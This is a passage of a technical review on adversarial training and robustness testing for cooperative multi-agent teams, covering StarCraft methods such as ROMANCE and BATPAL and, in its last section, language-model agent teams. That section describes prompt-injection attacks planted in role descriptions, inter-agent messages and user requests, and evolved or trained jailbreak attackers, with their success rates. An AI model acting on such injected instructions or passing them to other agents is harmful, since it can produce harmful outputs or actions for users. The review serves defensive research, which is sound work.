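In the guarding example, the method could start with one defence, which puts both guards on the healer, and one attack, also on the healer. The best new attack is on the front line, and the best defence against that is to put both guards there. The table now holds two attacks and two defences, and in its solution each side chooses between its two policies with probability ½. No new policy on either side improves on this, so the method stops at 55%. Deterministic policies are enough because the draw at the start of a battle picks one policy for the whole team, which amounts to a shared coin.

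*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses PSRO to protect messages between agents. The attacker alters the messages of the agents it has taken over, and is penalised for moving them far from the originals. The defence is a filter between senders and receivers. One part estimates the probability that a message needs repair, and the other rebuilds the suspicious ones. The rebuilding part also trains on unaltered messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that wrongly flagging a message does little harm.

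A filter trained once against a fixed attacker is easy to defeat, because the next attacker can train against it. Xue and colleagues therefore treat training as a zero-sum game between filters and attackers, and use PSRO to add new versions of each. They call the method R-MACRL and report that it makes several existing communication methods much more robust. The filter is a single policy, so it avoids the coordination failures that two defending policies can have.

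PSRO needs much more computation as the sets grow. After $n$ generations the table has $n^2$ pairings, so 800 generations would need 640,000. At 50 battles each, that is 32 million battles, not counting training. PSRO suits a few generations with long training in each, while ROMANCE runs many short generations and estimates one score per attacker.

### A faster-learning attacker

Another way to prevent cycles is to let one side adapt much faster than the other. If the attacker reaches a near-best response after every small change in the team, the team always trains against something close to its worst case. Training then doesn't push the team far towards a defence that the attacker would immediately get around.

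Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) prove in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* that an extreme version of alternating training reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. In each round, every team member independently takes one small gradient step on its own policy, and the adversary then switches to an exact best response. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and depends on the sum of the players' action counts rather than their far larger product.

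The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The game has finitely many states and actions, and every player sees the full state.
- Policies depend only on the current state and store a separate probability for every action in every state, so neural networks and memory are outside the proof.
- There is one adversary, and it finds an exact best response in every round.
- Every state has some chance of being the starting state.

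*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) weakens the requirement for exact knowledge of the game. Its algorithm learns only from the rewards players receive for the actions they take, and it still needs only polynomially many samples. Neither result covers agents that see only part of the state, as agents in SMAC normally do.

A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result for a team. In the guarding example, it is a Nash equilibrium for both guards to protect the healer while the attacker targets the front line, since a guard that moves alone makes things worse. The team gets 30% there. At another equilibrium, all three players choose at random and the team gets 32.5%. The outcome depends on the starting point. If each guard starts with a probability above $7/9$ of guarding the healer, the gradient pushes both probabilities towards 1 and the team ends at 30%. If they start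 between ½ and $7/9$, they drift back towards ½ and the team's result approaches 32.5%. The theorem guarantees that training settles, but the team still can't reach the 55% that shared randomness would give.

Kazari and Dán use this framework for BATPAL and describe its game as a partially observable adversarial team Markov game. They replace the exact best response with simultaneous gradient updates, and the attackers' learning rate $\alpha$ should be at least as high as the team's rate $\beta$. The team's policy then hardly changes from an attacker's point of view.

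In the experiments both rates are 0.0005, which nominally meets this condition. But each attacker network learns only when the algorithm draws its severity level. On 2s3z with four levels, this happens in about 24% of the iterations, while the team learns in all of them. Each attacker therefore learns at roughly a quarter of the team's speed, the opposite of what the theory requires. Just to match the attackers' average speed, the team's rate would have to fall to about 0.00012. For comparison, Kazari and Dán's version of the generalised max-min method uses 0.0001 for the team and 0.0005 for the attacker.

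BATPAL performs well despite this, and its average rewards level off in all four environments. The severity limits may help, because an attacker that must stay in its level cannot switch to whichever weakness the team has just left open. Kazari and Dán did not report results with other pairs of rates, so it is unclear whether faster attackers would have produced a more robust team.

Their results show that an attacker's training can stop far short of a best response. On 2s3z, the EIR-MAPPO team won 20% of battles against the attacker from its own training but only 7% against BATPAL's most severe attacker, which had trained against a different team. The RAP team won 58% and 8%, respectively. If either team's own attacker had been a best response, no other attacker would have lowered the win rate further. Kazari and Dán attribute the gap to local stationary points, where small changes to the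 attacker's policy no longer help it, although a very different policy would.

Alternating quickly can also be dangerous, as *Taming the Adversary* warns about RARL. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies the problem in linear systems with quadratic costs, one of the simplest settings in control. Even there, RARL's alternation could end with a policy that makes the system unstable if the starting policy was not robust enough. From a good enough start, a version with an inner and an outer loop provably reached the best solution. StarCraft teams are very different systems, but it probably helps them too to start from a competent policy, as WALL's training already does.

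### Starting with a weaker attacker

A curriculum makes the attacker stronger as the team improves. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2024), Reddi and colleagues begin with an adversary that often acts at random and gradually make it more rational.

Randomness can stop the cycle in the guarding example. Suppose the guards share a coin, and each side chooses between its two options with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{win rate}/\tau)$, where the win rate is its own, in percentage points. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. If $\tau$ is above 25, alternating responses settle at ½ and ½ from any starting point, because each response moves a player by less than its opponent has just moved. Below 25 they cycle again. At $\tau = 25$, an attacker with a 50-point gap between its two targets still picks the better one 88%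 of the time, so stopping the cycle here takes only moderate randomness.

If both sides keep making complete responses, the cycle returns as the attacker approaches full rationality. A curriculum therefore also needs small steps or a stored population. ROMANCE's penalty for hasty attacks also leaves the attackers somewhat random as a side effect.

### How much the training scheme matters

*Learning to Contest*, the study in which three training schemes gave similar results, uses a simpler game. Six agents share a resource over 100 steps, and at each step an agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimer takes all of it. If several claim, they split a fraction $1 - c$ and the rest is lost, so standing up to a free-rider wastes more of the resource when the contention level $c$ is higher. The cooperators train against one free-rider that learns alongside them, against four such free-riders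 (one per episode), or against a league that gains a new best response in each generation.

The study then freezes each team and trains a new free-rider against it. Each team's score is the new free-rider's share of the resource divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means the free-rider took everything. At $c = 0.3$, all three schemes averaged about 1.48. At $c = 0.5$, they ranged from 1.18 to 1.46 with overlapping confidence intervals. Teams trained against a free-rider that always claims the resource scored between 1.9 and 2.2 across all contention levels.

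The study ran each scheme only five times, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and it did not compare the schemes at the two highest levels of $c$, where defence is hardest. It also reports that training against a single free-rider is sensitive to the random seed at low contention, which is a reason to prefer a league even when the averages are similar.

The league also misses some strategies. The newly trained free-riders learned to hold back until the last quarter of an episode, when the cooperators had little time left to punish them. A scripted free-rider that always claims, regardless of punishment, did better, scoring 1.28 at $c = 0.3$ and 3.93 at $c = 0.9$. A league of learned opponents should therefore include a few scripted ones that ignore punishment.

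Yuan and colleagues' results qualify the conclusion that the opponent's ability to learn is what matters. On MMM, teams trained with RARL's single learned attacker won 41.5% of battles against unfamiliar evolved attackers, while teams trained with random attacks won 53.1%. The intervals overlap slightly, but the learned attacker clearly gave no advantage. The result may differ from the resource game's because random attacks in StarCraft vary from battle to battle, whereas a free-rider that always claims behaves the same way every time. A single learned attacker is therefore a reasonable start in a game with few kinds of attack, and a larger collection of attackers makes more sense on a map with ten units of three kinds.

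### Spotting a cycle in the learning curves

Plotting the team's win rate against its current attackers is a common way to follow training, but it can hide a cycle completely. In the guarding example, suppose that both guards start on the healer and that the attacker trains before the team in each generation. The table shows how each generation's team does against the attackers from every generation.

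| Team after | Attacker 1 (front line) | Attacker 2 (healer) | Attacker 3 (front line) | Attacker 4 (healer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Generation 2 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Generation 3 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Generation 4 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 |

The diagonal shows the win rate after each of the team's turns. It stays at 80%, so the problem looks solved. A curve that also includes the attackers' turns jumps between 80% and 30%. Healthy training produces similar jumps, but its low points rise over time, while here they stay at 30%. The whole table shows the difference most clearly. In healthy training, the numbers below the diagonal are high because later teams beat earlier attackers, while in a cycle they alternate between high and low.

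In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved teams of attacking and defending agents in a simulated computer network, either one side at a time against a fixed opponent or both together. When both sides evolved, the scores fluctuated, but each side's highs and lows were less extreme than when only one side evolved, and the peaks did not last as long. This pattern held for all four combinations of algorithm and agent design that they compared. The populations had only ten members, and each result came from few simulations, so some of the fluctuation may be noise.

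A lower peak under mutual adaptation is therefore not a sign of failure, since the opponent has improved too. The designer needs a fixed benchmark to tell lasting progress from each side merely adapting to the other. Yuan and colleagues plot ROMANCE's win rate against a fixed set of unfamiliar attackers in every generation, and on 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z it stays above the other methods throughout. Kazari and Dán's main curves show the team's reward against attackers that are still learning, so they cannot distinguish the two. Kazari and Dán also track the attackers' effect on the frozen reference team, which at least shows whether the attackers are drifting. Both papers average their curves over five runs, which can hide cycles that happen at different times in different runs, so individual runs are worth plotting.

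### The cost of training

Kazari and Dán measured how long adversarial training takes compared with training an ordinary MAPPO team until it converges. They ran all the adversarial methods for the same number of game steps on the same hardware.

| Environment | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Generalised max-min | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| MMM | 3.53 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
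| Foraging | 2.44 | 2.10 | 2.27 | 1.98 |
| Spread | 4.21 | 3.54 | 3.90 | 3.28 |

Adversarial training of any kind took between two and four times as long as ordinary training, and about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long on 2s3z. The choice of adversarial method made less difference, with BATPAL taking 12% to 28% longer than RAP, the fastest of the four. BATPAL limits the extra time by playing the battles with the reference team in parallel on half of its simulators, so the current team gets fewer battles in the same number of steps.

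Kazari and Dán also measured how much extra training each severity level needs, by counting the steps until the average reward over all types reached 90% of the best clean result. Adding a fourth level raises the number of types per victim from four to five, counting "no attack", which is a 25% increase. The number of steps grew by close to 25% on 2s3z and by well under that in the other environments.

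The computation ROMANCE needs depends mainly on the population size and the two repeat counts. With a population of four attackers, each generation needs $4(N_{adv} + N_{ego})$ batches of battles. If the two counts are equal, half of the battles are used to train the attackers. The pseudocode also records the team's experience in those battles, and QMIX can learn from old battles, so a careful implementation could reuse them to train the team.

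## Testing the trained team

Training curves are a poor measure of robustness because the attackers change along with the team. In a proper test, the finished team is frozen and plays against opponents chosen to test it. Its win rate against any one opponent is an upper limit on its worst-case win rate, so if one attacker holds it to 40% wins, its worst case is 40% or lower. Surviving an attack gives no lower limit, because a stronger attacker may exist.

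### A test in five parts

| Opponent | What a poor result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean performance) | Training damaged the team's ordinary cooperation | How it copes with any attack |
| Random disturbance | The team cannot absorb ordinary faults | Attacks aimed at the worst moment |
| Attackers from the team's own training | Training stopped too early, or the team forgot old attacks | Whether the team only learned these attackers' habits |
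| Attackers made by other methods | The team's defence is too narrow | Weaknesses that only this team has |
| New attackers trained against the frozen team | An opponent that can practise against the team will beat it | Attacks that training failed to find |

The random disturbance should have the same budget as the attackers, so that the difference between the two results measures the value of choosing victims and moments well. The last test is the most informative and the easiest to do badly. A tester could run it as follows:

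1. Fix the attacker's powers and budget before looking at any results.
2. Freeze the team and train at least five attackers from different random starts, with several learning rates, until the team's return stops falling.
3. Play each attacker against the team with every possible victim, and keep the strongest few.
4. Play those few again in fresh battles, and report only the new results.
5. Repeat all of this for each team that came out of a separate training run.

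The fresh battles in step 4 correct for luck. Suppose the team would win exactly 50% of its battles against each of 20 attackers in the long run. With 50 battles against each, the standard error is 7 points, so the lowest of the 20 measured win rates will be around 37% by chance alone. More battles also make the final figure more precise. At a true win rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 battles and 1.3 with 1,000.

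A tester should report both the mean and the worst result. The mean describes performance against faults or intruders who know nothing about the team. The worst result matters when an intruder can study the team first.

### ROMANCE's main results

Yuan and colleagues tested five training methods on six maps, with no attacker, with random attacks and with evolved attackers. The table gives the mean win rates, in percent, over five training runs for two of the maps, 2s3z (budget of eight) and 8m (budget of five).

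| Training method | 2s3z, no attack | 2s3z, random | 2s3z, evolved | 8m, no attack | 8m, random | 8m, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 92.8 | 78.8 | 26.7 | 98.2 | 66.2 | 42.7 |
| Random attacks | 98.0 | 83.9 | 48.3 | 98.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| RARL | 96.4 | 84.3 | 56.1 | 95.3 | 75.7 | 66.3 |
| RAP | 98.1 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| ROMANCE | 97.9 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 94.3 | 76.2 | 86.2 |

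On 2s3z, every kind of training with attacks improved clean performance over plain QMIX. Yuan and colleagues suspect the attacks make the agents explore more. On 8m, ROMANCE's clean win rate was about four points below plain QMIX's, a difference about as large as its confidence interval.

Testing only against random attacks can understate the benefit of adversarial training. On 2s3z, ROMANCE beats plain QMIX by 10 points under random attacks and by 55 under evolved attackers.

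ROMANCE leads RAP by 17.5 points on 2s3z but by only 1.8 on 8m, well within that map's confidence intervals of ±5.1 and ±8.9. In a rank test over the five runs, ROMANCE was significantly better than RAP on four of the six maps under evolved attackers and on one under random attacks. Consistency may matter as much as the mean. On 2s3z under evolved attackers, RAP's interval was ±11.9 points, compared with ±0.8 for ROMANCE, so someone who deploys a single RAP team could easily get one that does much worse than the 64% average.

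The evolved attackers were new to all the teams, but they came from extra runs of ROMANCE's search. They behave like ROMANCE's training attackers, so the test mixes the third and fourth parts of the protocol. Using them probably favours ROMANCE, but the attackers trained against ROMANCE's teams, so they may have learned those teams' weaknesses better than those of RAP's teams.

ROMANCE's advantage is smaller when the attacks come from an outside generator. Under the Wolfpack attack, its average lead over RAP was less than a point. The advantage also shrinks or disappears when an attacker controls one unit for the whole battle, though it holds when only the attack budget changes.

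Yuan and colleagues did not train new attackers against each finished team. Their 81.6% is therefore evidence that ROMANCE also protects against other attackers of the same family, but it is little evidence of how a team would perform against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

### BATPAL's cross-test

Kazari and Dán came closer to the full protocol. They trained five kinds of team and played them all against the same ten attackers, each controlling one victim for a whole episode. Four attackers came from BATPAL's training, one for each severity level. Three came from training the rival methods, EIR-MAPPO, generalised max-min and RAP. The last three were new to every team and differed in how much they tried to look normal.

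These are the win rates in percent on 2s3z. The last column is for teams that trained against only that row's attack and had information about it. The last two rows summarise the ten attacks.

| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Generalised max-min | RAP | MAPPO | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Severity level 1 (mildest) | 66 | 49 | 84 | 79 | 58 | 96 |
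| Severity level 2 | 55 | 12 | 18 | 39 | 11 | 94 |
| Severity level 3 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 73 |
| Severity level 4 (worst) | 70 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 38 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 65 |
| Trained against generalised max-min | 50 | 15 | 64 | 47 | 8 | 69 |
| Trained against RAP | 51 | 19 | 1 | 58 | 0 | 64 |
| Minimises the team's reward | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| Also tries to look normal | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
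| Tries harder to look normal | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 38 | 90 |
| Mean of the ten attacks | 59 | 25 | 27 | 37 | 13 | 78 |
| Worst of the ten attacks | 38 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 64 |

RAP drops from 58% against its own attackers to 8% against BATPAL's most severe one, and generalised max-min drops from 64% against its own attacker to 1% against RAP's. These drops show why the third part of the protocol is not enough. A researcher who tested these teams only against their own attackers would have thought them fairly robust.

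BATPAL has the best mean and the best worst case on 2s3z, but generalised max-min beats it by 18 points against the mildest attacker, and RAP is slightly ahead against the attacker that tries hardest to look normal. Generalised max-min and RAP also do better than BATPAL against their own attackers. Across all four tasks, BATPAL beats the other four methods in 29 of 40 combinations of task and attack. Its largest shortfall is in the foraging game, where it scores 0.38 against generalised max-min's attacker, compared with 0.68 for generalised max-min.

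Four of the ten attackers came from BATPAL's own training, which gives it an advantage. Without those four, BATPAL's mean lead over RAP on 2s3z shrinks from 21 points to 16, so this advantage doesn't explain most of the lead.

The best team can also depend on whether teams are ranked by their average or their worst result. Kazari and Dán ran an additional test on 11m, a map of Marines, with the first seven attackers in the table. BATPAL had the best average, 61% to RAP's 59%. But BATPAL fell to 29% against the attacker trained against EIR-MAPPO, while the lowest results for RAP and EIR-MAPPO were 40% and 39%. RAP is the better choice on this map for someone who expects a determined intruder.

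#### What the averages hide

Each win rate is an average over all possible victims. BATPAL's 72% against the reward-minimising attacker could mean that it wins about 72% of battles whichever unit the attacker takes, or that it wins 90% with four of the victims and never with the fifth, since $4 \times 90 / 5 = 72$. An intruder who can choose the victim would pick the fifth. Reporting the win rate for each victim would take no extra battles.

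The foraging and Spread scores also need care because Kazari and Dán rescaled them. In foraging, a score of 0 stands for a reward of 0.40 and a score of 1 for 0.74. Against the reward-minimising attacker, BATPAL scored 0.35 and RAP 0.26, which correspond to rewards of about 0.52 and 0.49, so BATPAL's lead is much smaller in reward than in score.

In Spread, the ordinary MAPPO team beat RAP's team under all ten attacks, and also when nobody attacked (0.99 versus 0.57). Training against a population can therefore produce a worse team than training without adversaries, and a comparison that left out the ordinary team would not have shown this.

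#### How far the worst case could fall

BATPAL reaches 72% against the reward-minimising attacker, close to the 75% reached by the team that was told what it faced. Kazari and Dán conclude that their method often achieves almost no regret. That is true for this attacker, but BATPAL reaches only 38% against the attacker that EIR-MAPPO trained with, even though that attacker never practised against BATPAL's team.

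The reward-minimising attacker was therefore far from a best response, and so were BATPAL's four training attackers, none of which brought the team below 55%. Kazari and Dán explain the rival methods' results by saying that the attackers got stuck in training, but this applies to BATPAL as well. BATPAL's worst case on 2s3z is therefore at most 38%, and attackers trained from several starts against the frozen team might lower it further.

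The cross-test results also don't include the spread between training runs, so a lead of a few points, as on MMM, may come from luck. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gaps on 2s3z, which are larger.

### Failures that need no attacker

A team can also fail to coordinate without any attacker, and a clean win rate of 98% does not reveal what goes wrong in the other 2%. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a cheap way to find the starting positions where this happens. Agents that share one reward should roughly agree on how well an episode will go. Their tool, DisQ, adds up the disagreement between every pair of agents at the start:

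$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \Big|.$$

It first measures $D$ at the start of 25 episodes and sets a threshold that about one start in ten exceeds. It then runs only episodes whose starting $D$ is above that threshold. In one example, two agents both expected a reward of roughly −40, but their estimates differed by 4.5, which was above the threshold of 3.79. The episode ended with a reward of −83.

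Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% for random starts. They tested DisQ on a game in which one agent knows the target but cannot move, and the other has to reach the target by listening to the first. When each agent had its own network, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. DisQ combined with a genetic search for bad starting positions found 1,008 in 4,444 episodes, a failure rate of 23%. The genetic search alone had a failure rate of 11%.

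DisQ does not work in every setting. In Spread with three agents sharing one network, filtering random starts with DisQ lowered the failure rate to 3.4%, while the genetic search alone raised it to 21%. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, 85% of the shared-network team's failures involved no large disagreement at any step, so DisQ could not have found them. DisQ was also unreliable for half-trained teams, whose value estimates are still poor.

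A low reward does not prove a coordination failure, because one agent may have played badly. In Spread with two agents and separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes, so they were only loosely associated with failure.

DisQ would need changes before it could test the teams in ROMANCE's experiments. Gross and colleagues tested networks that each estimate the full return. QMIX trains only the combined value $Q_{tot}$, so its individual values can be on different scales, and a gap between them doesn't necessarily mean the agents disagree. MAPPO has no separate action values.

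Gross and colleagues also describe tools that interfere with the agents. RTCA uses an evolutionary search to pick the most critical agents and the worst joint action, then distorts what those agents see to induce that action. MASTest changes agents' actions and looks for varied failures, but it has to run each episode to the end before evaluating it. Gimitest, which they used to build DisQ, lets testers use such methods with standard simulators.

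### Attackers with limited access

A real intruder usually knows less than ROMANCE's test attackers, so it is also worth testing the team against less informed attackers. In their work on black-box attacks, Andam and colleagues tested two such attackers on 22 tasks. Both make small changes to what the agents see, of at most $\epsilon$ per entry.

The first attacker can read the observations but not the actions, rewards or policies. It trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's, and then looks for changes $\delta$ that make the prediction as wrong as possible:

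$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big\| f_\theta(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2.$$

The agents then see conflicting versions of the same situation. For example, two StarCraft units might each identify a different enemy as the weakest and stop concentrating their fire. The second attacker cannot read the observations, so it adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation, chosen so that different agents' patterns are orthogonal. With two agents and four-entry observations, one agent could get $\epsilon(+,+,+,+)$ and the other $\epsilon(+,-,+,-)$.

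The first attacker was surprisingly strong. On most of the StarCraft maps, it often did more damage than an attacker that had learned to imitate the team's policy, which requires seeing the team's actions as well as its observations. On two maps it came close to an attacker with full access. It needed as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations. The second attacker did well in foraging and in a warehouse game, but on three of the six StarCraft maps it was hardly better than random noise.

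When a limited attacker succeeds, it exposes a weakness that a realistic intruder could exploit. A better informed intruder might still succeed where a limited one fails, so limited attackers cannot replace attackers trained against the frozen team. Andam and colleagues attacked ordinary MAPPO and QMIX teams, so their results don't show whether adversarial training like ROMANCE or BATPAL would help.

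Two of their practices are worth copying. For random disturbance, they tried five kinds of noise and reported the most harmful one at each size, which makes a much harder baseline than a single kind. They also measured episode length, and in one foraging task the attack made episodes 286% longer at the largest $\epsilon$. A team that still finishes the job but takes almost four times as long may use far more energy than its owner can supply.

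### Other disturbances and recovery

A team that passes these tests under one kind of disturbance may fail under another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with three standard algorithms on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed observations or actions, either slightly for all agents or more strongly for one, and varied the physics of the environment.

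Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another. A policy that withstood action noise on all agents could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. Policies that performed better without disturbances also tended to be more robust to mild ones, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances grew. Performance without disturbances is therefore a poor guide to robustness against severe attacks, which matter most.

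The study also separates robustness from resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance ends. The researchers measure resilience by starting an episode in the state a disturbance left behind and letting the team play on undisturbed. A win rate under ROMANCE's attackers mixes the two, because the team has to recover once the attacker runs out of changes. A tester could separate them on 2s3z by saving the state after the eighth change and comparing how often the trained team and an ordinary team win from there. If both recover equally well, the adversarial training improved only the team's ability to limit the damage during the attack.

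In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings of the learning algorithm affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. One set of better settings, including early stopping of updates and a higher learning rate for the value network, made specialised robust methods 66% more robust on average. That gain is larger than many of the gaps between methods in robustness papers. A new method may therefore beat older ones only because its designers tuned it carefully and left the older ones at their default settings.

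### Outside the simulator

The environments that Li, Mao and colleagues call "real-world" are simulators built from models of physical robots or from recorded traffic and power data. The AMI experiment, however, used ten physical gathering robots. Li and colleagues trained the team and the attackers in a simulator, froze the policies, and ran each of five attack methods ten times on an indoor floor.

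The attacker's reward was the distance between the robots. AMI earned more reward than every other method, 5.43 more on average than the best of them, and the difference was statistically significant. It also came first in the simulator, so an attacker trained entirely in simulation can keep its advantage on real hardware.

The robots had ordinary training, however, so the experiment tested attacks and not defences. Yuan and colleagues, Kazari and Dán, and the WALL paper all tested their hardened teams only in simulators. It is unknown whether a team's learned defence still works with the delays, slipping wheels and noisy sensors of physical robots, since the team could mistake these for signs of an attack.

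### A checklist for robustness claims

- Does the paper state the attacker's powers and budget, and do they match the failure you expect?
- Is there an ordinary team in the comparison, so that you can see whether the attacks do any harm and whether the defence is worth its cost?
- Did the researchers train new attackers against each finished team, from several starts, and show that the team's return had stopped falling?
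- Did some of the test attackers come from someone else's method?
- Does any attacker trained for a different team do more damage than the one trained for this team? If so, the second one had not converged.
- Can you see the worst result as well as the mean, across attackers, victims and training runs?
- Do the clean results include a measure that can still fall, such as the time taken, when the win rate is close to 100%?
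- Did the baselines get the same amount of tuning and training, with attackers of the same strength?
- Is there a team trained for the specific attack, to show how much of the loss a better defence could have avoided?
- Are the scores on their original scale, and are the gaps larger than the spread between training runs?

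## Applying the method to teams of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have used the same scheme to protect teams of language-model agents that work together by sending each other text. One agent might analyse a maths problem, another solve it and a third check the answer. An attacker can plant harmful instructions in an agent's role description, in a message between agents or in the user's request, and the other agents may act on them or pass them on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats a compromised team member as a threat new to these systems and lists only a handful of dedicated benchmarks.

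### What changes when the actions are text

ROMANCE's attacker forces a unit to take the action on its list with the lowest estimated value. A language-model agent's action is a whole reply rather than a choice from a list, and no network estimates the value of every possible reply, so the attacker has to search for harmful texts or learn to write them.

In StarCraft the attacker tries to lower the team's reward, but an attacker on a language-model team usually tries to make the team produce a harmful answer. The team could prevent this by refusing every request, so its reward has to combine safety with success at the task.

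Many of these methods train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the update makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. If every reply gets the same score, the model learns nothing, so attacks that always succeed or always fail are useless for training. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a single tool-using agent, therefore gives more weight to attacks that produce mixed results.

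### Evolving the attack texts

The researchers behind *Evo-MARL* trained a chain of three agents (an analyst, a solver and a verifier) that share one set of weights. They used versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. Random mutation and crossover produce new variants of the attack texts in a pool.
2. The algorithm picks one agent as the victim and inserts attack texts into its reply and into every later agent's reply.
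3. The team earns 1 point if its final answer is safe and 0.5 if it is correct, with penalties for unsafe or wrong answers.
4. GRPO updates the shared weights.
5. The attack texts that worked best seed the next generation.

The results in the table are percentages. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better. JailBreakV and HarmBench test a different team, in which an easily fooled agent that handles images answers first, and three text agents then decide whether to agree. The last two columns measure ordinary ability.

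| Team | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | Maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 22.6 | 69 | 17 | 43 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion, trained | 17.4 | 48 | 13 | 48 | 8.6 |
| 3 billion, untrained | 51.7 | 76 | 43 | 57 | 13.8 |
| 3 billion, trained | 46.5 | 68 | 36 | 60 | 15.2 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 24.0 | 36 | 44 | 65 | 34.8 |

Attack success fell in all six comparisons, so the training probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the test sets are small. Only the drop from 69% to 48% is clearly larger than chance differences between samples. The maths test had 100 problems, and each score has an error of about five points, so the results show no loss of ability but do not establish a gain.

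The researchers also point out that the trained 1.5-billion team was safer than the untrained 7-billion team on JailBreakV and MultiJail. The untrained 1.5-billion team was already safer on both, so training does not explain that result.

The experiment also doesn't show whether evolving the texts mattered, because the researchers did not train a team against the same pool without mutation and selection. They did not report how the pool changed, either.

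### Training the attackers

*AdvEvo-MARL* uses reinforcement learning to train attackers against the whole team. The attackers first learn to imitate about 4,000 examples of plain harmful requests rewritten to be more effective. Attackers and defenders then train together, each agent with its own model. The attackers are rewarded when the team's final output is harmful. The defenders are rewarded for safety, judged on both their own replies and the final output, and for solving maths problems. Safety counts twice as much as maths in the first half of training, and the weights swap in the second half.

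The researchers tested teams of three agents in three arrangements: a chain, a tree in which one agent summarises a discussion between the other two, and a complete network in which all the agents talk to each other. They compared the trained teams with ordinary teams and with teams that had an extra guard agent to check messages. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for the 7-billion-parameter models. The figures for inserted text are averages over three sets of tasks.

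| Attack | Arrangement | Ordinary team | With a guard agent | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's role description altered | Chain | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| | Tree | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| | Complete | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Text inserted into messages | Chain | 14 | 2 | under 1 |
| | Tree | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| | Complete | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| Text inserted into the user's request | Chain | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| | Tree | 30 | 9 | 3 |
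| | Complete | 31 | 14 | 11 |

Averaged over the nine rows, attack success was 26% for the ordinary team, 6% with a guard and 3% after adversarial training. A guard that needed no training achieved most of the improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter models, training lowered the average from 26% to 5%. The researchers object that a guard adds cost and leaves the team defenceless if an intruder takes over the guard, but they did not report a test of such a takeover.

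A team can give a safe final answer even if some of its agents behaved unsafely. The researchers also measured contagion, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at some point. In the complete network, with text inserted into messages, the 7-billion team's contagion averaged 27%, although only 4% of its final answers were harmful. The researchers write that contagion stayed below 35% in every setting, but their results include values up to 50%. Contagion matters for agents that can send emails or run code, because their actions can do harm before the team gives its final answer.

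The training largely preserved the teams' ordinary abilities. The 3-billion-parameter teams lost at most 3% on tests of maths, coding and science, and the 7-billion-parameter teams improved on all of them, although their training tasks were all in maths. One of these tests had only 60 questions, so each question was worth 1.7 points.

Two further comparisons support training the whole team against attackers that learn. Attacks that altered role descriptions had a 12% lower success rate against this team than against a team trained on a fixed set of attack texts, though the difference was slight for the other two attacks. The team was also 12% more robust than agents trained separately.

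#### A problem in the attackers' learning rule

It is unclear how much the attackers themselves learned after their warm-up. Each agent's update depends on its advantage, which the researchers define as its reward minus the average reward of its own side in the same episode:

$$\hat A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} r_j,$$

where $G$ is the set of attackers or the set of defenders. All attackers get the same reward for a harmful output. Suppose two attackers both format their replies correctly, which earns each of them 0.5. If the attack works, each gets 1.5, the average is 1.5 and both advantages are zero. If it fails, each gets −0.5, and the advantages are zero again. A lone attacker always has an advantage of zero. Under this formula, the attackers could learn to format their replies but not to choose attacks that work.

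The program may differ from the formula, for example by averaging over several episodes. The better results against learning attackers suggest that something useful changed. Testing early and late attackers against the same frozen team would have settled the question, but the researchers did not do this.

### Gradient or evolution

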